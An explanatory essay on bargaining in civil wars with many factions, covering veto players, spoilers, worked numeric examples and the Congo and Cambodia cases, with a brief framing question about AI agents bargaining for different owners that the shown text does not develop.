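# Veto Players and Spoilers in Civil Wars with Many Factions, and Whether AI Agents Would Behave Alike

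## Civil wars with more than two armed sides

A civil war is an armed conflict inside one state between its government and at least one organised rebel group. Much of the theory of how these wars end starts from well-known two-sided wars, such as the American and Chinese civil wars, but many civil wars have more than two sides. In a multiparty civil war, three or more factions fight. A faction is any armed organisation with its own leadership, including the government. Scholars disagree about how much the number of factions matters for peace. Some argue that each faction strong enough to block a settlement prolongs the war, and that factions left out of an agreement wreck it. Others find that a government can buy off divided rebels one at a time. The dispute also bears on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction, if many of them come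 to bargain with one another on behalf of different owners.

The Second Congo War (1998–2003) shows how many factions a civil war can have. The government in Kinshasa fought the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), which Jean-Pierre Bemba led with Ugandan support, and the Rally for Congolese Democracy (RCD), which Rwanda supported. Within a year the RCD had split in two. The larger part, RCD-Goma, held together, while the smaller, RCD-ML, kept splitting, and RCD-N was one of the fragments. The eastern provinces also had local militias called Mai-Mai, a Rwandan rebel army (ALiR) fighting Rwanda's troops, and two Burundian rebel groups fighting Burundi's. Rwanda and Uganda entered the war as allies but later fought each other on Congolese soil.

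An outsider cannot tell from such a list who has to agree before the fighting can stop. To work that out, most political scientists start with a simpler puzzle about two sides.

### War as a failure to bargain

Wars cause heavy losses, and the people who start them generally know it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two rational opponents do not avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand on something close to the result they expect from fighting. His article concerns states, but scholars of civil war have adopted almost all of its reasoning.

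Take a prize worth 100, say the revenue of a province, and two factions, A and B, each with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting costs each of them 5. A can expect half of 100, less 5, from going to war, which is 45. So can B. This figure is a faction's reservation value, the least it will accept rather than fight on. A will take any share above 45, and B will take any division that leaves it more than 45, which means any division in which A gets less than 55. Every split that gives A between 45 and 55 therefore suits both of them better than war, and the set of such splits is the bargaining range. (Fearon's own example has a cost of 20 each, which leaves whole-dollar settlements from 31 to 69.)

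If A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the prize, both prefer a deal to war when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The balance of strength determines where this range lies, but its width is the sum of the two costs. If each side's cost is 5 per cent of the prize and A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the range moves from 45–55 to 65–75 per cent and stays 10 points wide. A faction that can finance its war cheaply, from a mine or a foreign patron, therefore leaves less room for a deal than one that suffers heavy losses.

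Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that the range exists: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average result for certain, and the parties can divide the prize finely. Fearon thought indivisible stakes were a weak explanation for war, though the third assumption looks the most doubtful. Two claimants cannot share a throne, but they can add money or other concessions to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done over construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are a case of the commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. A lottery could divide the chances of getting the throne if the loser could be trusted to accept the draw.

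If a bargaining range nearly always exists, something must keep the parties from finding it or relying on it, and Fearon gives two main explanations.

One explanation is private information, meaning what a party knows about its own strength or resolve and its opponents do not. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, war would cost each of them 5, and each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each then wants at least 55, so no division satisfies both. If each believes its chance is 55 per cent, both would accept only an exactly equal split, which gives neither side more than it expects from war. Ten points of combined over-optimism are therefore enough to close the bargaining range. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational people with identical information should arrive at the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement about the odds must come from something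 only one side knows, such as the state of its army or the intentions of an ally. The sides could tell each other, but a weak faction gains from seeming strong and its opponent knows this, so honest statements carry little more weight than bluffs.

Fearon mentions another possibility, that competent analysts honestly differ because the world is complicated, but he sets it aside because his strict definition of rationality rules it out. This simplification is reasonable for two states whose armies have observed each other for decades, but less so for eastern Congo in 1999, where an analyst would have had to guess which commanders would still be on the same side by the end of the year.

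Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side will later have reason to break. Suppose that A, now the government, and B agree on 50 each, and that the agreement requires B to hand in its weapons. Once B has disarmed, A might win a renewed war nine times in ten. Breaking the agreement would then bring A 90 less 5, or 85, instead of the agreed 50, and would leave B with 10 less 5, or 5. B can work this out before signing, and it does better to fight on for an expected 45 than to disarm for a promised 50 that is likely to become 5. The two sides therefore fight, even though both would prefer a 50–50 settlement that was honoured.

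Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argued that civil wars ordinarily face this problem. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, but factions in a civil war have to merge or disband theirs, and during the transition they can neither enforce the terms nor survive an attack. By her count, negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Refusal to talk does not explain the difference, since formal negotiations took place in 17 of her 41 civil wars and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire, though most then fell apart. She reports that talks always succeeded where an outside power undertook to enforce the terms, and usually failed where none did.

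That result is striking, but it rests on only 17 negotiations, and outside powers may well prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold. Walter grants that a guarantee cannot end a war the combatants want to continue. Fearon later raised another problem in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, which is that long wars supposedly sustained by distrust often end in a negotiated settlement. Distrust alone does not explain why rebels would reject the government's promises in the third year of a war and accept them in the fifteenth. Information and commitment probably both matter in most wars, but their relative importance is hard to measure from outside.

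The calculations so far involve two parties. Each additional party that must consent has its own reservation value, which has to be met from the same 100. This is the basis for the argument that more factions make settlement harder, so it matters a great deal whose consent is required.

### Veto players

The term "veto player" comes from the study of legislatures. In his 2002 book *Veto Players*, George Tsebelis applied it to any political actor able to stop a change in existing policy, such as a second chamber or a president. A law changes only if every veto player finds the proposed version at least as good as the existing one.

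David Cunningham (2011), in *A veto player theory of conflict bargaining*, applied the idea to civil war. His veto players are the actors who can block any end to the war until they are satisfied. The traditional picture of civil war has two, the state and one rebel group. There can be many more, though not every participant is a veto player.

The analogy with parliaments is imperfect in two ways that matter for the rest of the argument. Constitutions and seat counts determine who has a legislative veto, so an observer can usually work out in advance who holds one, though formal vetoes can fall out of use, as the British monarch's has. In a war, a veto rests on arms, and the parties have reason to exaggerate their strength, which makes it harder to tell who holds one. The result of refusing also differs, because blocking a bill leaves the old law in force, while a commander who blocks a settlement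 has to keep fighting, with the losses and expense that brings.

Cunningham therefore sets three criteria, which appear together in *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012), another chapter of his book. A veto player has its own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organisation, and the military capacity to continue the war alone. If two groups want exactly the same thing, a settlement that satisfies one satisfies the other, so they count as one. If a leader cannot bring the fighters along, the leader's decision to accept or reject a settlement has little effect. A group that would collapse without its allies cannot keep the war going to oppose a settlement.

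Applying the conditions to real organisations is harder than stating them, as three kinds of actor from the Congo show.

The breakup of the RCD may not have added a veto player. The smaller wing kept fragmenting, so its cohesion was doubtful at best. When it split off, foreign troops stood behind both the RCD's leader and his internal rival, which raises the question of how long the smaller wing could have fought without them. On this reading, RCD-Goma kept its veto and the fragments never acquired one. The split would have added a veto player if both halves had held together, been able to keep an army in the field, and wanted different things. A quarrel about who should lead may not meet that last condition. The number of veto players can also change from year to year. DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery (2023) describe civil war actors as splintering and then coalescing again, so one war may turn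 into several government–rebel pairs and back.

**A weak militia.** The Mai-Mai had aims of their own, mostly local ones, but they fail on cohesion. They were many bands without a common command, and no one could have signed an agreement for all of them. Their weakness in battle does not mean that they also fail on military capacity, since a weak group may still be able to fight on. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) argued in *It Takes Two* that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and concessions, whereas rebels who seem weak can prolong a war if they operate in the periphery, out of the government's reach, without becoming dangerous enough to extract an offer. Their data supported many of their hypotheses. A small but disciplined group in a forest might therefore meet all three conditions, while a larger one in open country near the capital might not.

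**An intervening state.** A foreign government that merely helps one side to win shares that side's preferences and adds no veto, but one with its own agenda does. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) treats such a government as another actor that must approve any settlement. Cunningham argues that outsiders have less reason to negotiate than local combatants, because they lose less by fighting and expect to gain less from a deal. Using data on the goals of every intervention in a civil war since the Second World War, he found that interventions with an independent agenda made wars substantially longer, and that their effect was much larger than that of interventions in general. Rwanda had its own agenda in Congo, where it was fighting ALiR, and sharing out ministries in Kinshasa would not have ended that conflict. Its army was cohesive, and according to International Crisis Group's *Hollow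 Peace Hopes in Shattered Congo*, the Congolese government knew it could not defeat Rwanda militarily. In 2002 Kinshasa negotiated separately with Rwanda and with Uganda.

Counting Rwanda, however, makes it unclear whether the RCD holds a separate veto. A veto player must be able to fight on alone, so the two together hold one veto if the RCD could not have continued without Rwandan troops, and two if it could have. Salzman (2008), in *Armed Groups in Peace Processes*, a legal study of the negotiations that ended the war, classes both the MLC and the RCD as veto players and discusses RCD-ML and RCD-N as possible spoilers. A reader who thinks that both big rebel movements depended on their patrons could as easily count Kinshasa, Rwanda and Uganda instead. Somewhere between three and five veto players seems defensible for the Congo, and that uncertainty affects any statistical study that needs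 a single number for each war.

Researchers are still extending the concept of veto players to new kinds of actor. *Transnational veto players in conflict negotiations* (2026) applies it to cross-border groups. Because their incentives and costs differ from those of the state at the negotiating table, these groups limit what that state can promise a mediator.

### Spoilers

The political scientist Stephen Stedman defines a spoiler as a leader or party that sees a peace as a threat and uses violence to undermine it. The term therefore applies only where a peace, or at least a peace process, exists.

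A faction is a veto player if it could sustain a war by itself, and a spoiler if it acts to wreck a peace agreement. Some veto players never become spoilers because they bargain hard, get enough, and sign. A spoiler may also be too weak to be a veto player, as when a tiny splinter group kills many people by bombing a signing ceremony. Salzman's treatment of the Congo draws roughly this distinction, with the large movements as veto players and the fragments of the RCD as spoilers.

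A single faction can also be both a veto player and a spoiler. On the fringes of the 2002 talks at Sun City in South Africa, Joseph Kabila's government struck a deal with Bemba's MLC under which Kabila would remain president for an interim period and Bemba would become prime minister. *The Politics of Conflict Resolution in the Democratic Republic of Congo* recounts that the deal left out RCD-Goma and some of the unarmed opposition. The International Crisis Group described Rwanda and the RCD as threatening to revive ethnic and regional tensions to prevent the country's reunification, and reported that the RCD had been talking up renewed hostilities since the talks. RCD-Goma had the strength to block a settlement and was threatening to use it against this one. Whether that made it a spoiler depends partly on whether a deal between its main enemy and its former partner in rebellion should count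 as a peace settlement.

### How researchers count wars and sides

Most statistics on this subject come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research programme at Uppsala University in Sweden. It counts a conflict as active in a calendar year if fighting between a state and an organised armed group, over the government or territory, causes at least 25 battle deaths, or about one a fortnight. This threshold is low enough to include small insurgencies that few people outside the country would call wars. It also means that a conflict's end depends on the last group still fighting. Twenty rebels who reject a settlement and go on ambushing patrols can keep a conflict on the list for years, though hardly anyone would say they hold a veto over the country's future.

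Researchers can also count by dyad, meaning one government paired with one rebel group. Kinshasa against the MLC is one dyad and Kinshasa against the RCD is another, but both belong to a single conflict over who governs the Congo. The choice of unit affects the results. Suppose a government fights three rebel groups and makes peace with one after four years, while its wars with the other two last ten years. A dataset of dyads records one war of four years and two of ten. A dataset of conflicts records one war of ten years and leaves out the separate peace. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan used dyads, which let them study how a rebel group's strength affects the length of its own fight. Neither unit includes battles between rebel groups, which the Uppsala programme records separately, so both leave out much of what happened in eastern Congo.

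Cunningham, writing on the Oxford University Politics Blog, used data compiled by the Uppsala programme and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In any given year from 1946 to 1999, about 20 per cent of active civil wars had more than two combatants. From 2000 to 2013, the figure was about 30 per cent. In 1992, 10 of 50 conflicts had more than two combatants, compared with 12 of 33 (36 per cent) in 2013.

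He concluded that the proportion of multiparty wars seems to be increasing. The single-year figures confirm this, but most of the increase comes from a decline in two-sided wars. Over those two decades, the number of two-sided wars fell from 40 to 21, as wars ended or fewer new ones began, while the number of multiparty wars rose only from 10 to 12.

A yearly count also overrepresents long wars. If one two-sided war lasting two years and one multiparty war lasting eight years began every year, there would eventually be two two-sided wars and eight multiparty wars active at any time. Multiparty wars would make up 80 per cent of active wars but only half of new ones. If multiparty wars do last longer, as Cunningham holds, his percentages overstate how often a new civil war turns out to have many sides.

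By Cunningham's count, a fifth of civil wars in the earlier period already had more than two combatants, and more than two thirds in the later period still had only two. The change was therefore smaller than is often supposed. VoxDev's *Fragmented civil wars* (2017), for example, contrasts the typical Cold War conflict, a proxy war between two well-defined camps, with the tangled alliances of Afghanistan, Libya, Somalia and Syria. Cunningham's figures stop in 2013, when the Syrian war was two years old. They also count all combatants, and a war with five combatants may contain only two or three that meet his conditions for a veto.

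## The case that each added faction makes peace harder

Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, argued that civil wars become harder to end as the number of veto players rises, and he developed the argument in his 2011 book. In his account, long wars are largely deliberate. A group that could stop today on tolerable terms may keep fighting because it expects better ones, and wars drag on because several groups make that choice at once. He argues that additional veto players leave fewer settlements that everyone would accept, make it harder to judge who is winning, reward whoever signs last, and keep the parties from combining into two stable camps.

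### Why more parties might bargain worse

If the existing parties' reservation values stay the same, adding a party whose consent is necessary can rule out possible settlements but cannot create new ones. Any settlement that three factions all prefer to war is also acceptable to any two of them, but the third may reject terms the other two would accept. The deal that Kabila and Bemba struck around the Sun City talks suited them both, but it left out RCD-Goma, and no division of posts could settle Rwanda's war with the ALiR rebels. Terms acceptable to Kabila, Bemba, RCD-Goma and Rwanda would have had to deal with both the posts and the rebels.

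Parties also learn less from fighting when there are many of them. In a war between two sides, one side's loss of a town is the other's gain, and both can revise their expectations from the same event. If a government fighting two rebel groups loses a town to one of them, the other group cannot tell whether the army is weak everywhere or has sent its best troops elsewhere. The victors may not know either, and so may overestimate their strength at the next round of talks. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham 2012) argues that in Rwanda, where one government fought one rebel group, the two sides learned from the fighting what they would have to concede. In Syria, by contrast, rebel groups fought one another as well as the government, foreign states intervened on several sides, and at many points an observer could not have said who was winning.

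An agreement that needs everyone's consent is worth little until the last party signs, which gives each party a reason to sign last. Suppose a government needs two rebel leaders to sign and one has done so. The settlement now depends on the other, who can ask for more than the first received. Both leaders can foresee this before the talks open, so both prefer to wait. Waiting also protects a leader from finding out later that a rival got better terms. This can cause a long delay even if both leaders would accept an average deal today.

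Cunningham argues that alliances shift with the issue under discussion, so negotiators can't easily avoid much of this by grouping the parties into two blocs with one delegation each. Two rebel movements may agree that the president must go but disagree about who should command the new army, and one of them may side with the government on that question. The MLC bargained for itself, even though RCD-Goma might have seemed a natural partner against Kinshasa.

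Cunningham (2011), in *Bargaining and fighting in Rwanda and Burundi*, compared Rwanda's two-party war of 1990–4 with Burundi's multiparty war of 1991–2008. Peace was much harder to negotiate in Burundi, where talks went on for about a decade, and he attributes the difference to holding out, unequal information and shifting alliances. The comparison provides some evidence of how additional parties prolong a war, which a correlation between the number of parties and the length of a war cannot provide. But it covers only two wars, and Rwanda's is an awkward example of successful bargaining because the settlement there collapsed into genocide in 1994.

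Cunningham's list of what went wrong in Burundi leaves out the shortage of mutually acceptable settlements. Simple arithmetic suggests why that part of the theory might be weaker than the others.

### Three claimants to a prize of 100

In an invented example, with numbers that are not Cunningham's, a government and two rebel groups are fighting over a prize of 100 that they can divide as finely as they like. The government has a 50 per cent chance of winning all of it, the larger rebel group 30 per cent and the smaller one 20 per cent. All three agree on these chances, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won.

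Their reservation values are 45, 25 and 15, which total 85, so a settlement is possible, with 15 left to share. Dividing the prize 50–30–20, for example, gives each party 5 more than it expects from war.

The third faction has widened the bargaining range, which was only 10 in the two-sided case. The argument that another party can only shorten the list of settlements held the other parties' demands constant, but here they change. If a rebel side with a 50 per cent chance splits into groups with 30 and 20, the two groups together will accept 40, where the united movement wanted 45, because there are now two armies to pay for. If the total cost of the war stayed at 10 regardless of the number of groups, the amount to share would also stay at 10, so additional factions do not reduce it under either assumption.

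The parties have trouble agreeing on who gets the 15. Each wants to sign last and take all of it, which would still leave the other two no worse off than in a war. If each holds out for the whole 15, the government claims 60, the larger rebel group 40 and the smaller one 30, for a total of 130. In the two-sided case, the same behaviour produces two claims of 55, totalling 110.

In general, *n* factions that each face a war cost of *c* have *nc* to share if they settle. If each claims all of it, their claims total 100 + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*. With a cost of 5, four factions claim 160 and five claim 200. The amount to share grows in proportion to the number of factions, but the excess of claims over the prize grows roughly with the square of that number. Each faction that holds out also has to give up more before the claims fit within the prize, so there is more to haggle over, even though every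 one of these wars has a settlement that would suit all the factions.

Adding parties also lowers the chance that all of them accept the same offer. If each party independently accepts a given offer with probability 0.8, two parties both accept it 64 per cent of the time, and four all accept it only 41 per cent of the time. If talks repeat until an offer succeeds, two parties need about 1.6 rounds on average and four need about 2.4. In this calculation the extra parties only delay agreement, but in a war each round may take a year. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because leaders watch one another. When one signs, others may be persuaded to sign too, or to demand more.

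The example assumed that the factions agree on their chances. Since the settlement leaves 15 to share, three factions can be over-optimistic by up to 15 points in total before the bargaining range closes, compared with 10 points for two, which is 5 points each in both cases. If their errors were random, and as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, some would cancel out, and a third faction would make it slightly less likely that errors closed the range. Cunningham's argument about information therefore holds only if factions misjudge their chances by more, or correct their mistakes more slowly, when there are more of them. Battles with several participants are ambiguous, which is a good reason to expect this, but a larger number of parties does not guarantee it.

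Trust also becomes more complicated, because each party to a settlement must promise every other party not to attack. Two parties make two such promises, three make six, and four make twelve. In the example, the smaller rebel group has to ask whether the government will keep its word, whether the larger group will, and whether the two might agree to divide its 20 once it has disarmed, even if neither would dare to try this alone.

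If the prize can be divided and the factions agree on each side's chances of winning, adding a faction does not by itself remove the bargaining range. Extra factions make peace harder when some hold out for better terms, when factions misjudge each other's strength or break promises, or when the prize cannot be divided and no settlement can satisfy every faction's aims.

### Holding out alone

Even the incentive to sign last has a limit. In a three-way war the government must split its army between two fronts. Once it makes peace with the larger rebel group, it can move the troops from that front against the smaller one. Suppose this cuts the smaller group's chance of winning from 20 per cent to 10. Its reservation value falls from 15 to 5, and the leader who meant to demand 30 as the last signatory may now have to take 6. A leader who sees this coming will want to avoid being last, so the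 groups may race to sign.

Which pressure is stronger depends mainly on what the others lose if the last group doesn't sign. The smaller group can ask for a great deal if nothing takes effect until it signs, or if it operates in a region the army can't reach even with more troops. It can ask for little if the government is content to make peace with the larger group and contain the smaller one. Governments sometimes go further and buy off rebel commanders one at a time, so they don't need the group as a whole to sign.

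Outsiders also influence the bargaining. Cunningham (2011), in *Designing peace processes in multi-party civil wars*, concedes that up to that point his theory treats bargaining mainly as taking place among the veto players. In both Rwanda and Burundi, international actors had a large say in who took part, what was on the agenda and how firmly anyone would enforce the result. A mediator weakens the last holdout's position by announcing that an agreement will take effect with or without it, and strengthens that position by insisting on unanimity. Mediators do not seem to follow any settled rule in making these choices. In her study of the Congolese talks, Salzman found no clear strategy for deciding which armed groups get a seat.

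### When the parties can pair off

The 50–30–20 settlement gives each faction more than it expects from a war of all against all, but it may still fail if two factions can join forces against the third. Suppose that because allies no longer have to guard against each other, any pair's chance of winning is 15 points higher than its members' separate chances added together. The government and the larger rebel group would then win 95 per cent of the time, the government and the smaller group 85 per cent, and the two rebel groups 65 per cent. After subtracting 5 per member for losses from fighting, the three pairs expect 85, 75 and 55.

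No division of 100 gives every pair that much, so some pair always has a reason to fight. The pairs' shares would have to total 215, but they always total 200 because each faction belongs to two pairs. If the split is 55–30–15, the government and the smaller group together hold 70 and could expect 75 by attacking the larger one. Raising the government to 60 at the larger group's expense satisfies that pair but leaves the two rebel groups with 40, when they could expect 55 by fighting the government together. This is a stronger version of Cunningham's point about shifting alliances, because here alliances shift even with only one issue.

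This argument assumes that allies trust each other to share what they win. Economists who have studied power struggles inside juntas give a reason to doubt that. If three members hold different amounts of power, and none has more than the other two combined, any two can remove the third. But the weaker of the two would then face a stronger partner alone, with good reason to expect to be removed next. It does better to refuse, so all three may stay in place. The smaller rebel group in the example is in the same position. If it helps the government destroy its larger rival, it removes the only other force keeping the government busy. Commitment problems therefore hamper alliances as well as settlements.

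In *Multiple Threats to Peace* (2010), the economist Debraj Ray found another way for peace to fail, even when the prize is divisible, everyone knows the odds, and society can commit itself to any set of payments. In his model, groups defined by region, religion or class can each threaten to fight everyone else, who would then defend themselves as one body. A group with a tenth of the population would divide the prize among few people if it won, so each member has nine times as much to gain as a member of the majority. If the cost of effort rises with its square, each of them fights three times as hard, and the group wins one time in four. By Ray's formulas, rebellion is worth about 15.6 per cent of the prize to this group after the cost of effort, while an equal division gives it only 10.

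Society could pay one such group to stay quiet. But if society consists of ten such groups, they need about 156 in total and only 100 is available, so any split leaves at least one group better off fighting. Even if war destroyed a third of the prize, each group would still expect slightly more than a tenth of the original prize from fighting. Ray compares this to class, regional and religious challenges to the Indian state, where a transfer designed to address one social divide may do nothing about another.

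The result qualifies the arithmetic of the three claimants, but only when groups are both small and numerous. With the same formulas, three groups with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the population would together need about 87 out of 100, so a settlement exists. Ray also assumes that members of a group do not leave the fighting to others, which is a lot to expect of a tenth of a population but more reasonable for a disciplined armed organisation. Where his assumptions hold, the number of potential rebels matters as Cunningham supposes, though through a different mechanism. The ten groups' chances of success belong to ten different wars, so they do not have to add up to 100.

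### Aims that no settlement can combine

Many civil wars are fought over a single policy that everyone will have to live under, such as whether a region will be autonomous or the state will have an official religion. In *More dangerous than dyads* (2016), Max Gallop modelled three parties bargaining over such a policy. The parties are states, but the reasoning also applies to factions in a civil war. Each party has a preferred policy, a level of strength and a cost of war. Whoever wins a war sets the policy, and a party is worse off the further that policy is from the one it prefers.

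In an example with invented numbers, regional autonomy is measured from 0 to 100, three equally strong factions want 0, 50 and 100, and the harm from fighting a war is as bad for each faction as an outcome 5 points further from its aim. If only the two extreme factions existed, each would expect a war to leave it 50 points from its aim on average, or 55 with the harm from fighting, so both would accept any level between 45 and 55. Once the moderate faction is added, the faction that wants 0 could fight the moderates instead, with an even chance of ending at 0 or 50. That war would leave it 25 points from its aim on average, or 30 with the harm from fighting, so it now rejects anything above 30. By the same calculation, the faction that wants 100 rejects anything below 70, which leaves no level that both extreme factions prefer to fighting the moderates.

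Gallop also lets the third party join the fighting, and in this example that prevents war. Suppose the faction that wants 0 attacks the moderates. The faction that wants 100 expects to end up 75 points from its aim if it stays out, but only 55 points away, including the cost, if it joins, so it will join. In a three-way war the attacker also expects to end up 55 points from its aim, including the cost. Accepting 50 leaves it only 50 points away, so the threat of a wider war keeps all three at the compromise. But Gallop shows that for some combinations of strength, aims and cost, two parties fight while the third stays out, and for others all three fight, even though there is no private information and no one would break an agreement.

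He reports that disputes between states became wars about 15 per cent of the time when they had more than two parties, about 10 per cent when they had exactly three, and 2 per cent when they had two. These figures fit the model, but they could also arise because more serious disputes draw in more parties.

Gallop and Ray disagree about which kinds of stakes are dangerous. In Gallop's model, three fully informed parties who can make binding agreements will always find an acceptable division of a divisible good, while a dispute over policy can end in war. Ray finds that a divisible prize invites conflict when there are many small groups, and that disputes over public goods can be easier to settle. The difference seems to come largely from whether groups can be compensated with money. In Ray's model, a society can adopt the policy that its largest group prefers and compensate everyone else.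 No group then gains by fighting, provided that the people outside any group also share a common preference of their own. Gallop's parties bargain over the policy alone. Ray accepts that for some demands, such as the official supremacy of one religion, there may be no payment the other side would accept. Gallop's model seems the better guide to wars over demands of that sort, and Ray's to wars over oil revenue, though most civil wars involve both.

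### Number and distance

Erin Jenne, another political scientist, has objected that the number of parties does not measure how far their aims diverge. Many parties with similar aims may settle more easily than two with opposed aims.

The autonomy scale supports the part of her objection about many parties. Suppose the factions want levels between 0 and 10 instead of between 0 and 100, and war still costs each of them 5. A level of 5 is then at most 5 points from what any faction wants, so accepting it is no worse for a faction than fighting a war it was certain to win. This holds for three factions or thirty. If the range of aims is no wider than twice the cost of war, the number of factions doesn't affect whether an acceptable compromise exists. Having more factions could still slow the talks, since each leader can wait for someone else to sign.

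Two factions that want 0 and 100 always have a compromise available in this model if they know each other's strength and can trust each other. But 10 points of combined over-optimism are enough to eliminate it. If the same two factions wanted 0 and 10, both could be certain of victory and still have no reason to reject 5. The further apart two factions' aims are, the worse every other obstacle becomes, because each side has more to lose from a mistake or a broken promise.

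Cunningham partly anticipated Jenne's objection. Under his conditions, a dozen rebel bands with the same programme do not inflate the count of veto players. He also predicted that wars would last longer when they include veto players who are stronger or have more extreme preferences. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* gives some support to both predictions, and clearer support to the effect of number. But the count ignores how much separate veto players differ, so two movements that disagree over a minor point of the constitution add as much to it as two that disagree over whether the country should exist. A measure of the distance between the parties' positions would be more informative, but researchers would have to infer it from the public demands of leaders who have reasons to exaggerate.

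The prediction about strength also seems to conflict with Cunningham's work with Gleditsch and Salehyan, which found that strong rebels tended to bring short wars and early concessions. Both can be right if the effect of strength depends on how many groups the government must satisfy. A rebel group that can threaten the capital gives the government good reason to offer terms quickly. When the government must satisfy several groups at once, a strong group can also hold out longest for a better offer, and the others may have to wait with it.

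## The case that spoilers wreck peace agreements

Cunningham's theory mainly concerns the bargaining that leads to a settlement, but some agreements collapse after the parties have signed them. Stephen Stedman argued in 1997 that the biggest risk in making peace comes from spoilers, and he published a slightly different version of the argument as *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000). Pearlman's *Spoiling Inside and Out* (2009) cites a count in which 31 of the 38 peace accords signed between 1988 and 1998 lasted no more than three years. That count does not separate the accords that spoilers wrecked from those that failed for other reasons, such as a government being unable to pay its demobilised soldiers.

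If spoilers are the main reason peace agreements fail, each additional faction not only makes an agreement less likely but also makes a signed one more likely to collapse, because one more group might turn against the terms. How much the risk of collapse rises depends on what one hostile faction can do and whether anyone can stop it.

### Stedman's types

Walter argues that factions break agreements out of fear, which an outside guarantor can remove. Stedman thinks this leaves out leaders who want something no guarantee can provide. Some sign only to gain time, and others would accept peace but keep pressing for better terms. His examples do not quite refute Walter. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA signed an agreement in 1991 and went back to war in 1992, but a defender of Walter could say that nobody had guaranteed the agreement, since the United Nations had a small budget and left the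 two armies to demobilise themselves.

Stedman sorts spoilers partly by position. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to carry out important parts of it. An outside spoiler refuses to join, or the other parties exclude it. Insiders tend to cheat quietly, because the agreement benefits them for as long as their opponents go on disarming. They comply enough to seem sincere and keep their own army usable. Outsiders have less to hide and more often turn to open violence, such as murdering moderates or carrying out massacres whenever the talks make progress. (Researchers often describe excluded rebel groups as a threat to peace, though Nilsson noted that few had tested the claim statistically.)

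He also sorts spoilers by their aims. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may make heavy sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not change that aim. A greedy spoiler falls between the two, with aims that grow when it expects to succeed with few losses and little risk, and shrink when the likely losses and risks rise.

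If the violence originates with the leader, replacing him can change the organisation. Stedman points out that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of government. If it originates with the followers, a leader who wants to comply may stall because he fears them.

Stedman calls the outside states and organisations that oversee an agreement its custodians, and he describes three ways they respond to spoilers. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it asks for, whether protection, a larger share or recognition. Socialisation means setting rules of acceptable conduct, such as respect for election results, then rewarding or punishing the faction by those rules while trying to persuade it of their value. Coercion includes force and the threat of force. Custodians can also coerce less directly by announcing that the process will go ahead on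 a fixed date with or without the spoiler, which Stedman calls the departing train, or by threatening to withdraw their peacekeepers.

Inducement suits a limited spoiler, but a custodian can offer only what the factions already committed to peace will accept. A greedy spoiler may respond to each concession by asking for more, so Stedman recommends long-term socialisation, with penalties to set limits and some inducements to meet its real security needs. A total spoiler will never be satisfied, and concessions strengthen it. It also calls bluffs and wants peacekeepers to leave, so the UN's threat to withdraw from Rwanda in 1994 emboldened the excluded hardliners. Custodians can only defeat such a spoiler by force or continue the peace process without it, and few are willing to fight.

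### The Khmer Rouge and the departing train

Cambodia is Stedman's model for handling a total spoiler. Four factions signed the Paris Peace Accords in October 1991: the State of Cambodia (SOC), which ran the government in Phnom Penh; the royalist party FUNCINPEC; a smaller movement, the KPNLF; and the Khmer Rouge, which had caused nearly 2 million deaths during its three years in power. The accords provided for disarmament and multiparty elections under a UN mission, UNTAC.

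The Khmer Rouge occasionally cooperated. Its representative sat on the transitional council, but its soldiers broke the ceasefire and attacked a UN helicopter. In May 1992 they turned back a convoy carrying the head of the mission, Yasushi Akashi, and its military commander, General John Sanderson. In June the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, saying that Vietnamese forces were still in the country and that UNTAC had not taken control of the SOC's administration.

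Observers disagreed about what this meant. Some thought the Khmer Rouge had a moderate wing that wanted peace but had been frightened by its enemies. This was plausible, because rioters instigated by the SOC had attacked a Khmer Rouge spokesman when he tried to open an office in Phnom Penh. Others thought the movement had signed only for tactical reasons. UNTAC's deputy commander wanted a show of strength. Akashi and Sanderson refused, partly because their force was not equipped for an offensive and partly because of the other factions. FUNCINPEC and the KPNLF had more bargaining power while the SOC also had to worry about the Khmer Rouge, and if UNTAC weakened the Khmer Rouge, the SOC might try to win outright.

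Akashi first examined the demands. He found that the Khmer Rouge used "foreign forces" to mean all foreigners, including ethnic Vietnamese civilians. It also wanted the SOC's administration destroyed, though UNTAC had no staff to replace it. In July 1992 Akashi wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the movement was not sincerely committed to the peace and was trying to gain what it had failed to win in battle or at the Paris negotiations. He recommended patient persuasion combined with steady pressure on its trade in gems and timber.

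UNTAC then went ahead with the election and left the Khmer Rouge free to rejoin. Sanderson moved his battalions to protect the polls, with help from soldiers of the other three factions. China and Thailand, on which the Khmer Rouge had relied, accepted a non-binding resolution on economic sanctions and supported the election. The Khmer Rouge stepped up its attacks in March and April 1993 but launched no offensive against the voting in May. The group split in 1996, and in 1997 its own soldiers deposed its leader, Pol Pot.

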